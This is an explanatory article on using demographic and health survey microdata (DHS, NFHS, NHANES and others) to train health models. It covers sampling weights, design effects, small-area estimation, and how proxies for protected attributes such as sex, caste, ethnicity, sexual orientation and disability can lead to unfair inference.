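# Demographic and health surveys as training data for health machine learning: proxy attributes and the risk of unfair inference

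## What national health surveys contain and why models are trained on them

A national health survey studies a representative sample of a country's population. Interviewers visit or telephone people, ask about their health and living conditions and, in some surveys, take measurements and blood samples. Health ministries use the results to estimate what clinics and death registers miss, such as how many children die before five or how many adults have undiagnosed diabetes. A survey programme repeats a survey at intervals using the same methods. The best-known international programme, the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), covers more than 90 low- and middle-income countries.

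Most programmes also release microdata, the records of individual people and households with names removed. Researchers use these records to train machine-learning models, programs that find patterns in known cases and apply them to new ones. A model might predict whether a woman has anaemia from her age, diet and housing.

Besides health, the records cover livestock, toilets, jobs, marriage and who lives in the house. These answers can reveal a person's sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or disability. A model trained without the ethnicity column can still treat ethnic groups differently, because other columns contain the same information.

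### The main programmes

Six programmes supply much of the survey data in health machine learning.

| Programme | People in the sample | Main topics | Physical measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS | Households in low- and middle-income countries; women aged 15–49 and, in most surveys, some men | Births, child deaths, contraception, vaccination, assets, water and sanitation | Height, weight, haemoglobin; HIV or malaria tests in some surveys |
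| NFHS (National Family Health Survey, India) | Households in every state; women aged 15–49 and some men | DHS topics, with results for each district | Height, weight, blood pressure, blood sugar; haemoglobin up to the 2019–21 round |
| LASI (Longitudinal Ageing Study in India) | Adults aged 45 and over, and their spouses | Chronic illness, work, pensions, family support, memory | Blood pressure, grip strength, lung function, blood spots |
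| NHANES (National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, US) | Residents of all ages outside institutions | Diet, medical history, health behaviour | Physical and dental examination; blood and urine tests |
| NHIS (National Health Interview Survey, US) | Households outside institutions | Insurance, access to care, illness, disability | None |
| BRFSS (Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, US) | Adults in each state, by telephone | Smoking, exercise, diagnoses, preventive care | None; people report their own height and weight |

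The Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS) began in 1984, and *When health data go dark* (Khaki, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) counts 452 surveys since then. A typical survey covers 5,000 to 30,000 households, according to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*. India's National Family Health Survey (NFHS) belongs to the same family but is far larger. *Lessons from one of the world's largest health surveys* (Ray, 2026) reports that the latest round, NFHS-6, covered nearly 679,000 households in 715 districts, with separate modules for the household, women, men and biological measurements. That round dropped the finger-prick test for anaemia because of doubts about its accuracy, so its data can't be used to train a model to predict anaemia.

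The three US programmes differ mainly in depth. NHANES covers only about 5,000 people a year, but each has interviews, examinations and laboratory tests, as Crosier (2025) describes in *NHANES, an Unsung Public Health Hero in Jeopardy*. BRFSS, which reaches more than 400,000 adults a year, and NHIS, which is between the two in size, rely on what people report. A person with undiagnosed diabetes can therefore count as diabetic in NHANES but not in the other two.

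NCHS, the US government's health statistics agency, defines the NHANES population as civilian and non-institutionalised, which excludes people in prisons and nursing homes. This matters for any claim about disability, since many people with severe disabilities live in institutions.

LASI is the only one of the six surveys that returns to the same people. The others recruit new respondents each time. When a model's inputs and diagnoses come from a single visit, its "predictions" are estimates of who has diabetes now, not who will develop it later.

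### The present state of the DHS

The DHS lost its main funder in early 2025. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) had paid for most of the programme through a contractor, the American company ICF. Accounts differ on when the funding ended. *Written evidence* (Abdel Ghany, 2026), submitted to a UK parliamentary committee, dates the termination to January. According to a New York Times report excerpted in *Effect of US government action on health information* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2025), the administrators learned on 25 February 2025 that the programme was to end at once. Brookings' *An ode to the Demographic and Health Survey Program* (2025) gives the same week, and The DHS Program itself gives February. The January date probably reflects the earlier freeze on US foreign aid. Khaki and colleagues report that from late January staff could no longer approve requests for data, so access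 closed to new users about a month before the contract ended on 25 February.

That contract was worth $236.8 million and was due to run from 2024 to 2029, according to *Demographic and Health Surveys reemerge with Gates funds after Trump cut* (Jerving, 2026). Its cancellation halted more than two dozen active surveys. In July 2025 the Gates Foundation (2025) committed $39,379,417 to ICF for 35 months, which funds the programme to June 2028. The archive then reopened to new users, as King reports in *Demographic and Health Survey (DHS) Data Again Available to New Users*.

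The archive is heavily used. Short Fabic (2026), who works at ICF, reports in *The Current Status of The Demographic and Health Surveys Program* that 5,677 users in 124 countries made 452,228 dataset downloads in the first quarter of 2026. The paper also reports six surveys released within six months and another 15 under way.

New data collection has still shrunk. Abdel Ghany notes that the emergency money pays to complete interrupted surveys in fewer than 15 priority countries, and that training and research on survey methods have stopped. Jerving adds that ICF has paused the five-yearly revision of the core questionnaire and that some countries have postponed their surveys. Old training data are therefore safe for now, but in some countries the newest records will be several years out of date before anyone replaces them. At a meeting in May 2026, Jacob Adetunji of the Gates Foundation said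 that the grant gives everyone three years to find a lasting solution, and added, "I don't really know what the result will be" (PRB, *Charting a Path Forward for the Demographic and Health Surveys Program*, 2026).

The US programmes also face cuts. AP's *Americans with disabilities worry about proposed changes to major national health survey* (2026) reports a government plan that could remove at least half of the NHIS questions.

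### How a sample becomes a data file

A simple random sample of a whole country would send interviewers to thousands of scattered addresses. Survey statisticians therefore sample in stages, as they did for the 2018 Nigeria DHS.

The statisticians divided each of Nigeria's 36 states and its capital territory into an urban and a rural part, which gave 74 strata. Sampling each stratum separately guarantees that the data include urban and rural households from every state. Within the strata, they selected 1,400 clusters, which are small areas such as a village or a few city blocks. An area's chance of selection was proportional to its number of households. Field staff then listed the households in each cluster and selected 30, for a planned total of 42,000.

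Sampling households in clusters reduces travel but makes estimates less precise. Neighbours tend to have similar water sources, incomes and infections, so 30 households in one village provide less information than 30 households spread across the country. Statisticians call this loss of precision the design effect.

Households also differ in their chance of entering the sample, and survey weights correct for this. A weight is the number of people or households in the population for which one respondent stands. Before corrections for non-response, it equals one divided by the probability of selection:

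weight = 1 / (probability of drawing the cluster × probability of drawing the household within it)

Suppose a stratum has 100,000 households and the statisticians draw 20 clusters from it. A village of 200 households has a 20 × 200 / 100,000 = 0.04 chance of selection. If the survey then samples 30 households in that village, each has a 30 / 200 = 0.15 chance. A household's overall chance is 0.04 × 0.15 = 0.006, so its weight is 1 / 0.006, or about 167. A second stratum has 400,000 households and also gets 20 clusters, so each household sampled there has a weight of about 667.

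Suppose that 40% of households in the first stratum lack electricity and 20% in the second. Both contribute 600 households, so a plain average gives 30%. The correct figure is the weighted one, 24%, because the second stratum is four times as large. DHS files store weights rescaled to average one, which doesn't change any percentage. NHANES statisticians create such imbalances on purpose when they oversample some minority groups to get enough cases for separate estimates.

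The finished microdata are tables in which each row is a household, a woman or a child, and each column is an answer or a measurement. The DHS converts every country's files to a standard layout that gives a question the same column name in every country, so code written for Nigeria's data needs few changes to run on Nepal's.

### How a model learns from the file

Most models in this field come from supervised learning, in which a developer gives a program many cases with known answers. Some columns serve as inputs. One column serves as the outcome label, the value that the model should predict, such as a measured haemoglobin level or a reported diagnosis. Write x for one person's inputs, y for the label and f for the model. Training searches for the f that makes the average of

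L(y, f(x))

as small as possible over all the people in the training data, where L is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. Unless the developer multiplies each penalty by the survey weight, the two strata in the example above count equally, although one holds four times as many households.

A model can also memorise its training cases, so developers hold back part of the file, often a fifth, as test data and measure accuracy only on that part. If they split the rows at random, women from the same village end up in both the training and test data, and the model can score well by recognising the village. Developers avoid this by assigning whole clusters to either the training or the test data.

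Researchers typically train models to predict health outcomes that the surveys measure. Anaemia models predict whether a person's haemoglobin is below a threshold, using inputs such as age, pregnancy, diet and household assets. HIV models are trained on the blood-test results that some DHS surveys include, so that health workers can decide whom to offer a test. Child mortality models have one row per child, because DHS interviewers ask women for the dates of all their births and of any deaths among those children. Diabetes models use either laboratory values from NHANES or self-reported diagnoses from NHIS and BRFSS.

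DHS staff compute a household wealth index from possessions, building materials and services such as piped water, rather than from income, which the survey does not ask about. Some researchers have trained models to predict this index from satellite images, and others use it as an input to models of disease.

### Why the data attract so many users

Researchers can download survey data for free, including results from thousands of blood samples that would be expensive to collect. *Papermills as another challenge to research integrity and trust in science* notes that anyone in any country can obtain NHANES data instantly. The latest NHANES release has more than 700 variables, and programmers have written at least five software libraries that load the files directly into a statistics program. DHS users must register first, but the data are still widely used. Abdel Ghany, Nur and colleagues (2026),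 in *In the wake of USAID cuts*, found at least 9,000 publications that draw on DHS data.

The same ease of access has produced a lot of weak research. In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched ten years of literature and found 341 papers that link one NHANES variable to one health condition. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October.

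Their case study is depression, which 28 of the papers linked to 28 predictors, each with a p-value below 0.05. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if no real association exists, so a researcher who tests enough variables will find some "significant" ones by luck. Suchak and colleagues applied a standard correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure. It ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest and replaces the one at rank k with

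p × m × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m) / k

With m = 28, the sum in brackets is about 3.93. The p-value in the paper on muscle mass, ranked 15th, rises from 0.008 to 0.059 and is no longer significant. The p-value for blood pressure, ranked last, rises from 0.044 to 0.173. Of the 28 findings, 13 remain significant.

Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of 28 is debatable, because nobody knows how many hypotheses researchers tested. Counting unpublished analyses that found nothing would raise the number and leave fewer significant results. Selective use of data also suggests a higher number. Of 14 papers on one inflammation index, only four used all the survey years available to them.

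Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, identified 411 NHANES papers that repeated another paper's pairing of exposure and outcome. The yearly count rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. To see whether language models could produce such papers, they had three chatbots rewrite published articles. Each rewrite took about two hours, and none reached the usual warning level in a leading plagiarism checker. This shows that the method works, but not how many of the 411 papers were produced that way.

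In one of their examples, three papers report that people with low vitamin D are more often depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey adjusted for food security and diet quality, and the association disappeared. Vitamin D was a proxy for poverty, and a prediction model with vitamin D among its inputs could use it the same way.

*Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) compared publication counts for 36 health datasets. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of NHANES papers grew 2.4-fold, while the number of DHS papers grew only 1.1-fold. Access rules may explain part of this difference, but the number of papers using China's retirement survey, which requires a formal application, grew 2.9-fold, so a registration form is at best a partial barrier.

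In response to formulaic papers, Frontiers has required independent external validation of all health-dataset studies since May 2025, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal bans drug safety database papers as they flood the literature* (2025), and PLOS now applies common standards for the research question and the age of the data. Most of these papers estimate associations and do not test a model on held-back records, so they are poor evidence about the quality of prediction models. However, a developer who tries hundreds of inputs and several outcomes runs the same risk of a chance finding, and external validation guards against it in both cases.

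### Newer kinds of model

Developers can now also use tabular foundation models, which are trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. A user supplies a table with known labels and gets predictions for new rows without a separate training run. The best-known family is TabPFN. *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) lists applications to coronary heart disease and infant temperament, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) adds screening for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age. Most of these examples use clinical data, but survey microdata have the same form, with mixed column types and many missing values, and there is no technical barrier to using them. These models are harder to audit because the user never sees the earlier training that shaped them.

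PRB describes three language-model tools that ICF is developing for the DHS: one processes raw data, one drafts survey reports, and one answers questions about DHS data in plain language. The drafting tool reached 86% accuracy in a test on Lesotho's report, which the developers had kept out of the training material. None of the tools predicts an individual's health, but the question-answering tool could let people who have never read a survey manual compare subgroups.

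### Protected attributes, proxies and unfair inference

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or disability, for which law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. The list varies by country. For example, caste is protected in Indian law but has no counterpart in most US statutes.

A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about a protected attribute. Z is a proxy for A if knowing Z changes the probability of A, that is, if P(A | Z) differs from P(A). If half of a sample are women but women make up 80% of those who fetch the household's water, then fetching water is a proxy for sex. A respondent's sex and their spouse's sex together identify a same-sex couple, though each alone reveals almost nothing about sexual orientation.

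"Unfair inference" has two meanings in this field that require different tests. The first is attribute inference, in which someone uses the data or a model to guess a person's protected attribute. The guess itself causes the harm. If an official in a country that punishes homosexuality guesses that a man is gay, the man is in danger whether or not the guess is right. Removing names from the data does not prevent this. The DHS also shifts the published location of each cluster, which makes respondents harder to find, but anyone who already knows a person's answers can still run them through a model.

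The second meaning concerns the health prediction. A model may be less accurate for one group, for example if it detects 80 of every 100 HIV infections among men but only 60 among women. It may also treat one group less favourably. Of two equally ill people, for example, the one from a minority may get a lower risk score and therefore no follow-up. This can happen even if nobody has guessed anyone's group, because the model can rely on proxies for it without anyone noticing.

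A difference in predictions between groups is not enough to prove this second kind of unfairness. Anaemia is more common among women of childbearing age than among men, so a model that gave both the same risk would serve women badly. The auditor has to check whether the gap in predictions matches a gap in actual health, which requires knowing who belongs to which group. If the survey did not record the attribute, the auditor may have to infer it, which may itself be the first kind of unfair inference.

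## Estimating disease levels and trends from a survey sample

An auditor needs to know how common a condition is to judge whether a model's predictions match people's actual health. An unweighted count from the survey microdata is biased because people had unequal chances of being selected, and it looks more precise than it is because the sample is clustered. Analysts correct for both problems, and they usually also adjust for age when comparing countries or years.

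### Weighting and age adjustment

Let y equal 1 for a respondent who has the condition and 0 for one who does not, and let w be the respondent's survey weight. The estimated prevalence is

p = Σ(w × y) / Σw

or the total weight of the people with the condition divided by the total weight of everyone. Oh, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Survey-aware Machine Learning*, applied this to 5,843 adults in the 2021–23 round of NHANES. In the raw data, 14.9% reported a diagnosis of diabetes. The weighted figure was 12.1%.

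Most of the gap probably comes from age, since NHANES deliberately recruits extra older people. The age shares below come from Oh and colleagues. The diabetes rates are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Age | Share of sample | Share of population | Diabetes rate (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20–39 | 25.7% | 35.4% | 3% |
| 40–59 | 28.6% | 33.5% | 12% |
| 60–79 | 40.1% | 26.5% | 22% |
| 80 and over | 5.6% | 4.6% | 22% |

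Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives 14.3% for the sample and 11.9% for the population, close to the two real figures.

Age standardisation uses the same arithmetic to compare populations. Suppose one country had the age mix in the second column and another the mix in the third. The first would record more diabetes, although people of the same age are equally likely to have it in both. An analyst who applies one fixed set of age shares to both countries gets the same rate for each, which correctly reflects their equal risk at each age. A ministry ordering insulin still needs the unadjusted rate, because that rate reflects how many patients it has to treat.

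### Standard errors that respect the design

A standard error measures how far an estimate would typically fall from the true value if the survey were repeated many times. For a simple random sample of n people it is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Many statistical programs still use this formula after the user applies weights. The percentage is then correct but the standard error is not, as the DHS Program's *About the Data* explains.

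For a cluster sample, a common approximation to the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of people per cluster and r measures how much more alike two people from one cluster are than two people from anywhere. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the size of the simple random sample that would be equally precise. If r is 0, clustering costs nothing. If r is 1, everyone in a village gives the same answer, and the effective size drops to the number of clusters, as PlasmoGenEpi's *The Design Effect* shows. The value of r depends on the question. It is high for water supply, which a whole village may share, and close to 0 for the sex of a newborn.

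Unequal weights reduce precision too. A standard approximation for their effect is

effective size = (Σw)² / Σw²

MacNell, Feinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing machine learning methods with complex survey data*, used 15,820 participants from the 1988–94 NHANES, whose weights ranged from 221 to 132,279. The reported mean and spread of the weights imply an effective sample size of about 6,260.

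These approximations help to plan a survey. Once it is finished, software calculates the standard error directly from the differences between clusters. It gives each respondent the value w(y − p) / Σw and adds up these values within each cluster. In a stratum with two clusters, whose totals are E₁ and E₂, the contribution to the variance is (E₁ − E₂)². The standard error is the square root of the sum of these contributions over all strata. Because it depends on how much the villages differ, interviewing more people in the same villages helps less and less. Adetunji and Adetunji (2026), in *svylearn*, give the formula for any number of clusters.

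In the diabetes example, the design-based standard error is 0.71 percentage points. The formula for a simple random sample would give about 0.43 for a prevalence of 12.1%. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a design effect of about 2.8, so the 5,843 respondents provide about as much precision as a simple random sample of 2,100.

Standard errors are harder to calculate for child mortality rates, because these rates combine births and deaths over several years. DHS statisticians use a jackknife, in which they leave out one cluster at a time, recalculate the rate and measure how much it changes. DHS reports also give DEFT, which IHSN's *Estimates of Sampling Error* defines as a ratio of standard errors. DEFT is the square root of the design effect used here, so a DEFT of 1.4 means a design effect of about 2.

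### Comparing two rounds

Suppose that two rounds of a survey each sample 1,000 people in clusters of 20, with r = 0.05. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, and each round has an effective size of about 513. Prevalence falls from 30% to 26%. To test whether the fall could be chance, an analyst divides it by its standard error:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant.

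| | Clustering ignored | Clustering respected |
|---|---|---|
| Effective size of each round | 1,000 | 513 |
| Standard error of the fall | 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
| z | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 95% confidence interval for the fall | 0.1 to 7.9 points | −1.5 to 9.5 points |

The figures in the second column are compatible with anything from a nine-point fall to a slight rise, although those in the first column would support a claim of progress. The survey would need about 1,900 people per round, in clusters of the same size, for a four-point fall to be statistically significant. The same correction applies to a model's error rates for different groups.

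Some changes are too large for sampling error to explain. Ray reports that the share of women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who are overweight or obese rose from 36.3% to 47.9% between the last two rounds of the NFHS. This rise of 11.6 points would be significant even with an effective sample size of 140 women per round, and a state sample includes thousands. But a standard error measures only sampling error, so it can't be used to tell whether the two rounds weighed the same kinds of women in the same way.

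### What breaks a trend

A change in testing method can look like a change in health. Using finger-prick blood, the NFHS recorded anaemia in 58.6% of children under five in 2015–16 and 67.1% in 2019–21. The next round dropped that test, and Ray suggests that planners use a separate national survey that draws blood from a vein. The two methods can give different haemoglobin levels for the same child, so a lower figure in the new survey might reflect the method rather than better nutrition. Testing some children both ways would let analysts measure the difference and adjust the older figures.

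Differing definitions cause the same problem. Oh and colleagues counted people as hypertensive if their measured blood pressure was at least 140/90, and found 20.6% in the unweighted 2021–23 sample. Kim, Rogers and Wang (2026), in *Machine learning models for chronic disease risks using complex survey data*, relied mainly on whether a doctor had ever told the person that they had high blood pressure, and found 37.0% in their 2007–12 training data, also unweighted. A reader comparing the two figures would think that hypertension had nearly halved. Much of the difference may come from patients whose medication controls their blood pressure, because they count as hypertensive only under the second definition.

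Surveys also drop questions from one round to the next. The latest NFHS tracks 101 core indicators, down from 131. Kim and colleagues found that NHANES had discontinued some variables between rounds and renamed others, so code that merges several years can lose a column without warning.

Falling response is harder to detect. Suppose 20% of a population is ill in both rounds of a survey. In the first round, 80% of both ill and healthy people take part, and the survey correctly finds that 20% are ill. In the second round, only 60% of ill people take part, while healthy people respond as before. The survey now finds that 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.64), or 15.8%, are ill, although nobody's health has changed. Survey weights can correct for low response among young men because the census gives their number, but they can't correct for low response among ill young men, whom the census doesn't count separately.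 *Bayesian Superpopulation Models for Population-Based Diabetes Surveillance* (Anthopolos, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports that non-response is getting worse in health surveys generally.

Missed rounds leave gaps that no correction can fill completely. Abdel Ghany estimates that the end of US funding affected about 60 planned DHS surveys, and the pandemic had already sharply reduced the number of surveys. If a country misses one round, its two nearest data points may be ten years apart, and a straight line between them would hide any rise and fall in that period. Child mortality estimates are less affected than most because mothers report the dates of past births and deaths, so the next survey can partly reconstruct the missing years, but it cannot recover missed haemoglobin tests. Gaps matter most where there is no other source, and Our World in Data counts 24 countries for which the UN's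 maternal mortality estimates rely on the DHS alone.

### Estimates for small areas and small groups

Health ministries often plan by district, but most DHS samples are large enough only for provinces or similar regions. Below that level, weighted estimates are often unreliable, according to *Direct-Assisted Bayesian Unit-level Modeling for Small Area Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence* (2024), which studies newborn deaths in Zambia. Suppose 25 of every 1,000 newborns die and a district's sample includes 200 births. The expected number of deaths is five, but chance could easily produce two or nine, which would make the district's estimated rate 10 or 45 per 1,000.

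Small-area models reduce this noise by borrowing strength, which means combining a district's own data with information from elsewhere. In its simplest form,

estimate = g × (district's own figure) + (1 − g) × (figure predicted from other data)

where g is the variance of true rates between districts divided by the sum of that variance and the district's sampling variance. Suppose true rates typically differ from the regional average of 20% by 5 points, and a district records 40% with a standard error of 10 points. Then g = 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2, and the estimate is 24%. With sixteen times as many respondents the standard error would be 2.5 points, g would be 0.8 and the estimate 36%.

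The predicted figure can be a regional average or the output of a regression on variables such as rainfall and distance to a road. Geospatial models also assume that nearby places are alike, which lets them estimate rates in places with no survey interviews. One analysis of under-five mortality, cited in *Small Area Estimation Methods for Multivariate Health and Demographic Outcomes* (2025), used 122 DHS surveys to cover 262 subregions of 35 African countries.

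Smoothing makes estimates more accurate on average, but it changes them most for groups with few respondents, which are often minorities. If the 40% in the example were a small ethnic group's true rate, the published figure of 24% would erase 16 of the 20 points between the group and its region. A district map can hide a group's rate even without smoothing. If a minority makes up a tenth of a district and has a rate of 50%, while everyone else has a rate of 20%, the map shows 23%. A model could therefore agree well with such figures in an audit and still badly underestimate the minority's risk.

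Assumptions about what is plausible carry the same danger. *Bayesian Multivariate Approach to Subnational mortality graduation with Age-Varying Smoothness* (2025) pools death rates across sexes and regions, partly to remove odd results such as lower mortality in old men than in old women. Such a result is usually noise when data are sparse, but if it were real in some group, the pooling would tend to erase it.

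Calibrating a model separately for each small group can widen the gaps between groups. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, predicted Americans' attitudes to AI from a survey of 4,591 people. Their method gives each person a set of possible answers that should include the true one 90% of the time. When they used one threshold for everybody, the share of sets that included the true answer differed by 13.5 points between the best- and worst-served of 12 groups defined by race and education. Separate thresholds, some based on only about 32 people, widened the gap to 14.7 points. Rafe and Das then pulled each group's threshold towards the common one, giving the group's own value a weight of n / (n + 50), where n is the group's sample size. This reduced the gap to 13.3 points, only slightly less than with a single threshold.

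A bigger dataset does not necessarily help either. Anthopolos and colleagues estimated childhood diabetes from the medical records of 3.7 million patients. They tested a popular method that estimates a rate for each combination of age, sex, ethnicity and county, using data from the other combinations to inform each estimate, and then weights the rates by census counts. One network in Florida had more than 600,000 patients, yet in every ethnic group except non-Hispanic white people, the typical combination had fewer than 50. In simulations, the method was markedly more biased when the sample was smaller.

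### From a population to a person

A survey can estimate a disease's prevalence to within one or two percentage points and still provide little information about any individual. A model that assigns every adult a 12.1% risk of diabetes matches the national prevalence exactly because its errors for individuals cancel out in the average, but it cannot distinguish people who have diabetes from those who don't. Surveying more people would make the prevalence estimate more precise but would not make this model more useful to a doctor.

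Better models face a similar problem when the condition is rare. Adetunji and Adetunji trained several algorithms on 1,743 NHANES participants, of whom 44 had a combination of heart, kidney and metabolic disease, a weighted prevalence of about 2%. The combined model had an area under the ROC curve of 0.82, meaning a randomly chosen case got a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-case 82% of the time. But its average precision was only 0.07, compared with about 0.02 for random guessing. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the condition, averaged here over possible cut-offs.

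Both figures can be true because healthy people far outnumber ill ones. If a model with a sensitivity and specificity of 75% screens 1,000 people, 20 of them ill, it detects 15 of the ill people and wrongly flags 245 of the 980 healthy ones. Only 15 of the 260 people it flags, about 6%, have the disease. Such a model could help to choose whom to test but could not replace the test.

### Training with and without weights

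A developer who wants a model to serve the population, and not just the sample, can weight the training penalty:

Σ(w × L(y, f(x))) / Σw

Many developers don't apply survey weights. *Communication and Health in Chronic Childhood Undernutrition* describes models trained on Ecuador's national child nutrition survey without weights, and limits its conclusions to the sample for that reason. Some of its models received the weights as an ordinary input column, which is different from weighting the data and carries its own risk. Weights depend on where people live and which groups the survey oversampled, so a weight column can be a proxy for region or ethnicity.

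The clearest effect of ignoring survey weights is to distort the evaluation of a model. MacNell and colleagues predicted deaths among NHANES participants and measured the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and precision. The model trained and tested without weights scored 81.9%, and the one trained and tested with them scored 77.4%. The unweighted model scored 77.0% when tested with weights, so the two models were about equally good, and the higher score came from measuring performance in the wrong population. In their simulations, the same pattern held for samples of 10,000, but results for small samples were inconsistent.

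Ignoring survey weights also makes confidence intervals less reliable. Adetunji and Adetunji drew 24,000 samples from simulated populations and checked how often a 95% interval for a model's average error contained the true value. On average, it did so 71% of the time without weights and 94% with them. In the worst scenario, the unweighted interval contained the true value less than 3% of the time. Keeping whole clusters together when splitting the data made almost no further difference, perhaps because the models had only two inputs and neither could identify a cluster.

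Evidence on weighting the training itself is mixed:

- Oh and colleagues predicted diabetes from age and body mass index. In one comparison, tested with weights, weighted training raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.809 to 0.830, with overlapping confidence intervals. In cross-validation, where a model predicts only people left out of its training, the order reversed, with 0.763 for weighted and 0.768 for unweighted training. The higher scores in the first comparison suggest that it tested the models on people they had already seen.
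- Kim and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration, trained four algorithms on 2007–12 data and tested them on 2013–14 data. On the plain, unweighted measure for hypertension, weighted training lowered the area for boosted trees from 0.829 to 0.807 and left random forests almost unchanged. The unweighted models have identical weighted and unweighted scores throughout, so Kim and colleagues apparently never tested them with weights. Their study therefore cannot settle which kind of training serves the population better.
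- A 2025 study by Si, Li and Leary, which Oh and colleagues review, found similar accuracy with and without weights when the outcome was rare.

One reason for the small differences is that models usually receive age, ethnicity and income as inputs. A flexible model can learn a separate risk for each group, so the number of people from each group in the training data matters less. Weighting can still change which proxies a model uses, even if its accuracy barely changes. For diabetes, one of Kim and colleagues' regression models kept 46 variables without weights and 52 with them. For hypertension, another kept 45 without weights and 35 with them.

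Weights can also disadvantage minorities. Suppose a survey oversamples a group so that it makes up 20% of respondents but only 5% of the population. The group contributes 20% of the training loss without weights but only 5% with them, so weighted training puts less emphasis on fitting the group well. Weighting improves predictions on average for the country but can worsen them for the oversampled group.

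If developers can make only one change, Oh and colleagues advise them to weight the evaluation. This is also sound advice for fairness checks, since unweighted results can understate the differences between groups. In Rafe and Das's survey, the gap between the best- and worst-served groups was 11.5 points without weights and 13.5 with them. For training, developers can fit the model with and without weights and compare the weighted evaluation results for each group.

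## Checking which protected attributes were recorded, and how

An auditor can compare a model's results for men and women, or for different castes, only if the survey recorded who belongs to each group. Survey designers decide whether to record an attribute, who supplies the answer and how many categories it has. These details are in the questionnaire and the codebook, which lists the meaning of each code in the data file.

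### Sex and gender

At the start of a DHS interview, one adult lists everyone in the household and says whether each person is male (coded 1) or female (coded 2). This answer also helps determine who is eligible for an individual interview. Depending on that adult's answer, a transgender woman could appear under either code, and nothing in the file would show that she is transgender.

Surveys that do record gender identity use one question or two. A one-step question asks people directly whether they are transgender, or which gender they are. A two-step question asks for sex at birth and then for current gender, so it also identifies transgender people who describe themselves only as women or men. Hawaii's version of the US telephone survey, the *HI BRFSS 2024 Questionnaire* (2024), has a module on sex at birth and another on sexual orientation and gender identity. In a later BRFSS questionnaire,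 the second module is titled only "Sexual Orientation". States choose which optional modules to use, so even the older data cover only part of the country.

### Ethnicity and caste

Each country writes its own list of ethnic groups for the DHS, which has no international list. Interviewers ask about ethnicity in the individual interview, so a child's record contains the mother's answer. Small groups are often grouped under "other". Nigeria has more than 250 ethnic groups, but its 2018 report names only about ten.

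Some countries' surveys do not record ethnicity. Rwanda's omit it because the government stopped recording ethnicity after the 1994 genocide, when killers used identity cards to find Tutsi. Tanzania's surveys omit it too. An auditor using either country's data has only indirect evidence of ethnicity, such as region.

In India, NFHS interviewers ask for the caste or tribe of the head of the household, then whether it is a scheduled caste, a scheduled tribe, an "other backward class" or none of these. The first two are legal categories that cover more than 1,000 castes and about 700 tribes, so a model could perform badly for one small caste with little effect on its average performance for the category. The law also limits scheduled-caste status to Hindus, Sikhs and Buddhists, so a Christian from the same community usually falls into another category.

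NHANES groups race and ethnicity into six categories: Mexican American, other Hispanic, and non-Hispanic white, black, Asian and "other race, including multiracial". American Indians are in the last one, so researchers can't use the public file to measure how well a diabetes model works for them, although they have some of the highest diabetes rates in the country. Until 2011 the same category also included Asian Americans.

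NHIS interviewers currently record the race and Hispanic ethnicity of everyone in the household, according to the *Detailed Outline of Topics in the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS)*. The form proposed for 2028 would record only each member's age and sex. The one adult selected for the full survey would also answer "Are you Hispanic or Latino?" and "What race or races are you?", and the race question would have five options.

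These options don't follow the 2024 federal standard, which merged the race and ethnicity questions and added a Middle Eastern or North African category. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) reports that agencies have backed away from that standard and that the White House budget office, OMB, has repeatedly postponed the deadline for their plans to adopt it. A Lebanese American would still have to choose from the older list, which counts Middle Eastern people as white.

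Andrus and Villeneuve (2022) point out in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* that the race people report can differ from the race others take them to be. If a doctor treats patients differently because of how they look, an audit based on self-reported race can miss part of the effect, even when the patients' answers are accurate.

### Sexual orientation

The proposed 2028 wording for the NHIS is "Do you think of yourself as…", followed by "Lesbian or gay", "Straight, that is, not lesbian or gay", "Bisexual", "Something else" and "I don't know the answer". Only adults get this question. Analysts often merge or drop the last two answers, which together include people who reject the other labels and people who did not understand the question. The question measures identity, not behaviour, so a man who has sex with men but considers himself straight counts as straight, which matters for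 a model of HIV risk.

Questions about sexual orientation are rare outside a few rich countries, and the DHS and NFHS questionnaires don't include any. Brazil's 2019 national health survey, an exception, recorded about 2% of adults as gay or bisexual, and about as many refused to answer.

### Disability

Most international surveys measure disability with the Washington Group Short Set, six questions written by a group working under the UN Statistical Commission. They cover seeing, hearing, walking or climbing steps, remembering or concentrating, self-care and communicating. Each has four possible answers: no difficulty, some difficulty, a lot of difficulty, or cannot do at all. By convention, people count as disabled if they give one of the last two answers to at least one question.

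None of the questions contains the word "disability", because many people reject the label. Span's *Wheelchair?* describes a survey of nearly 3,000 Americans aged 50 and older, in which fewer than 18% of those over 65 saw themselves as having a disability.

Since 2016 the DHS has offered countries an optional disability module with these six questions. One household member answers for everyone in the household aged five and over. Not every country uses the module, so a dataset merged from several countries may have disability data for only some of them.

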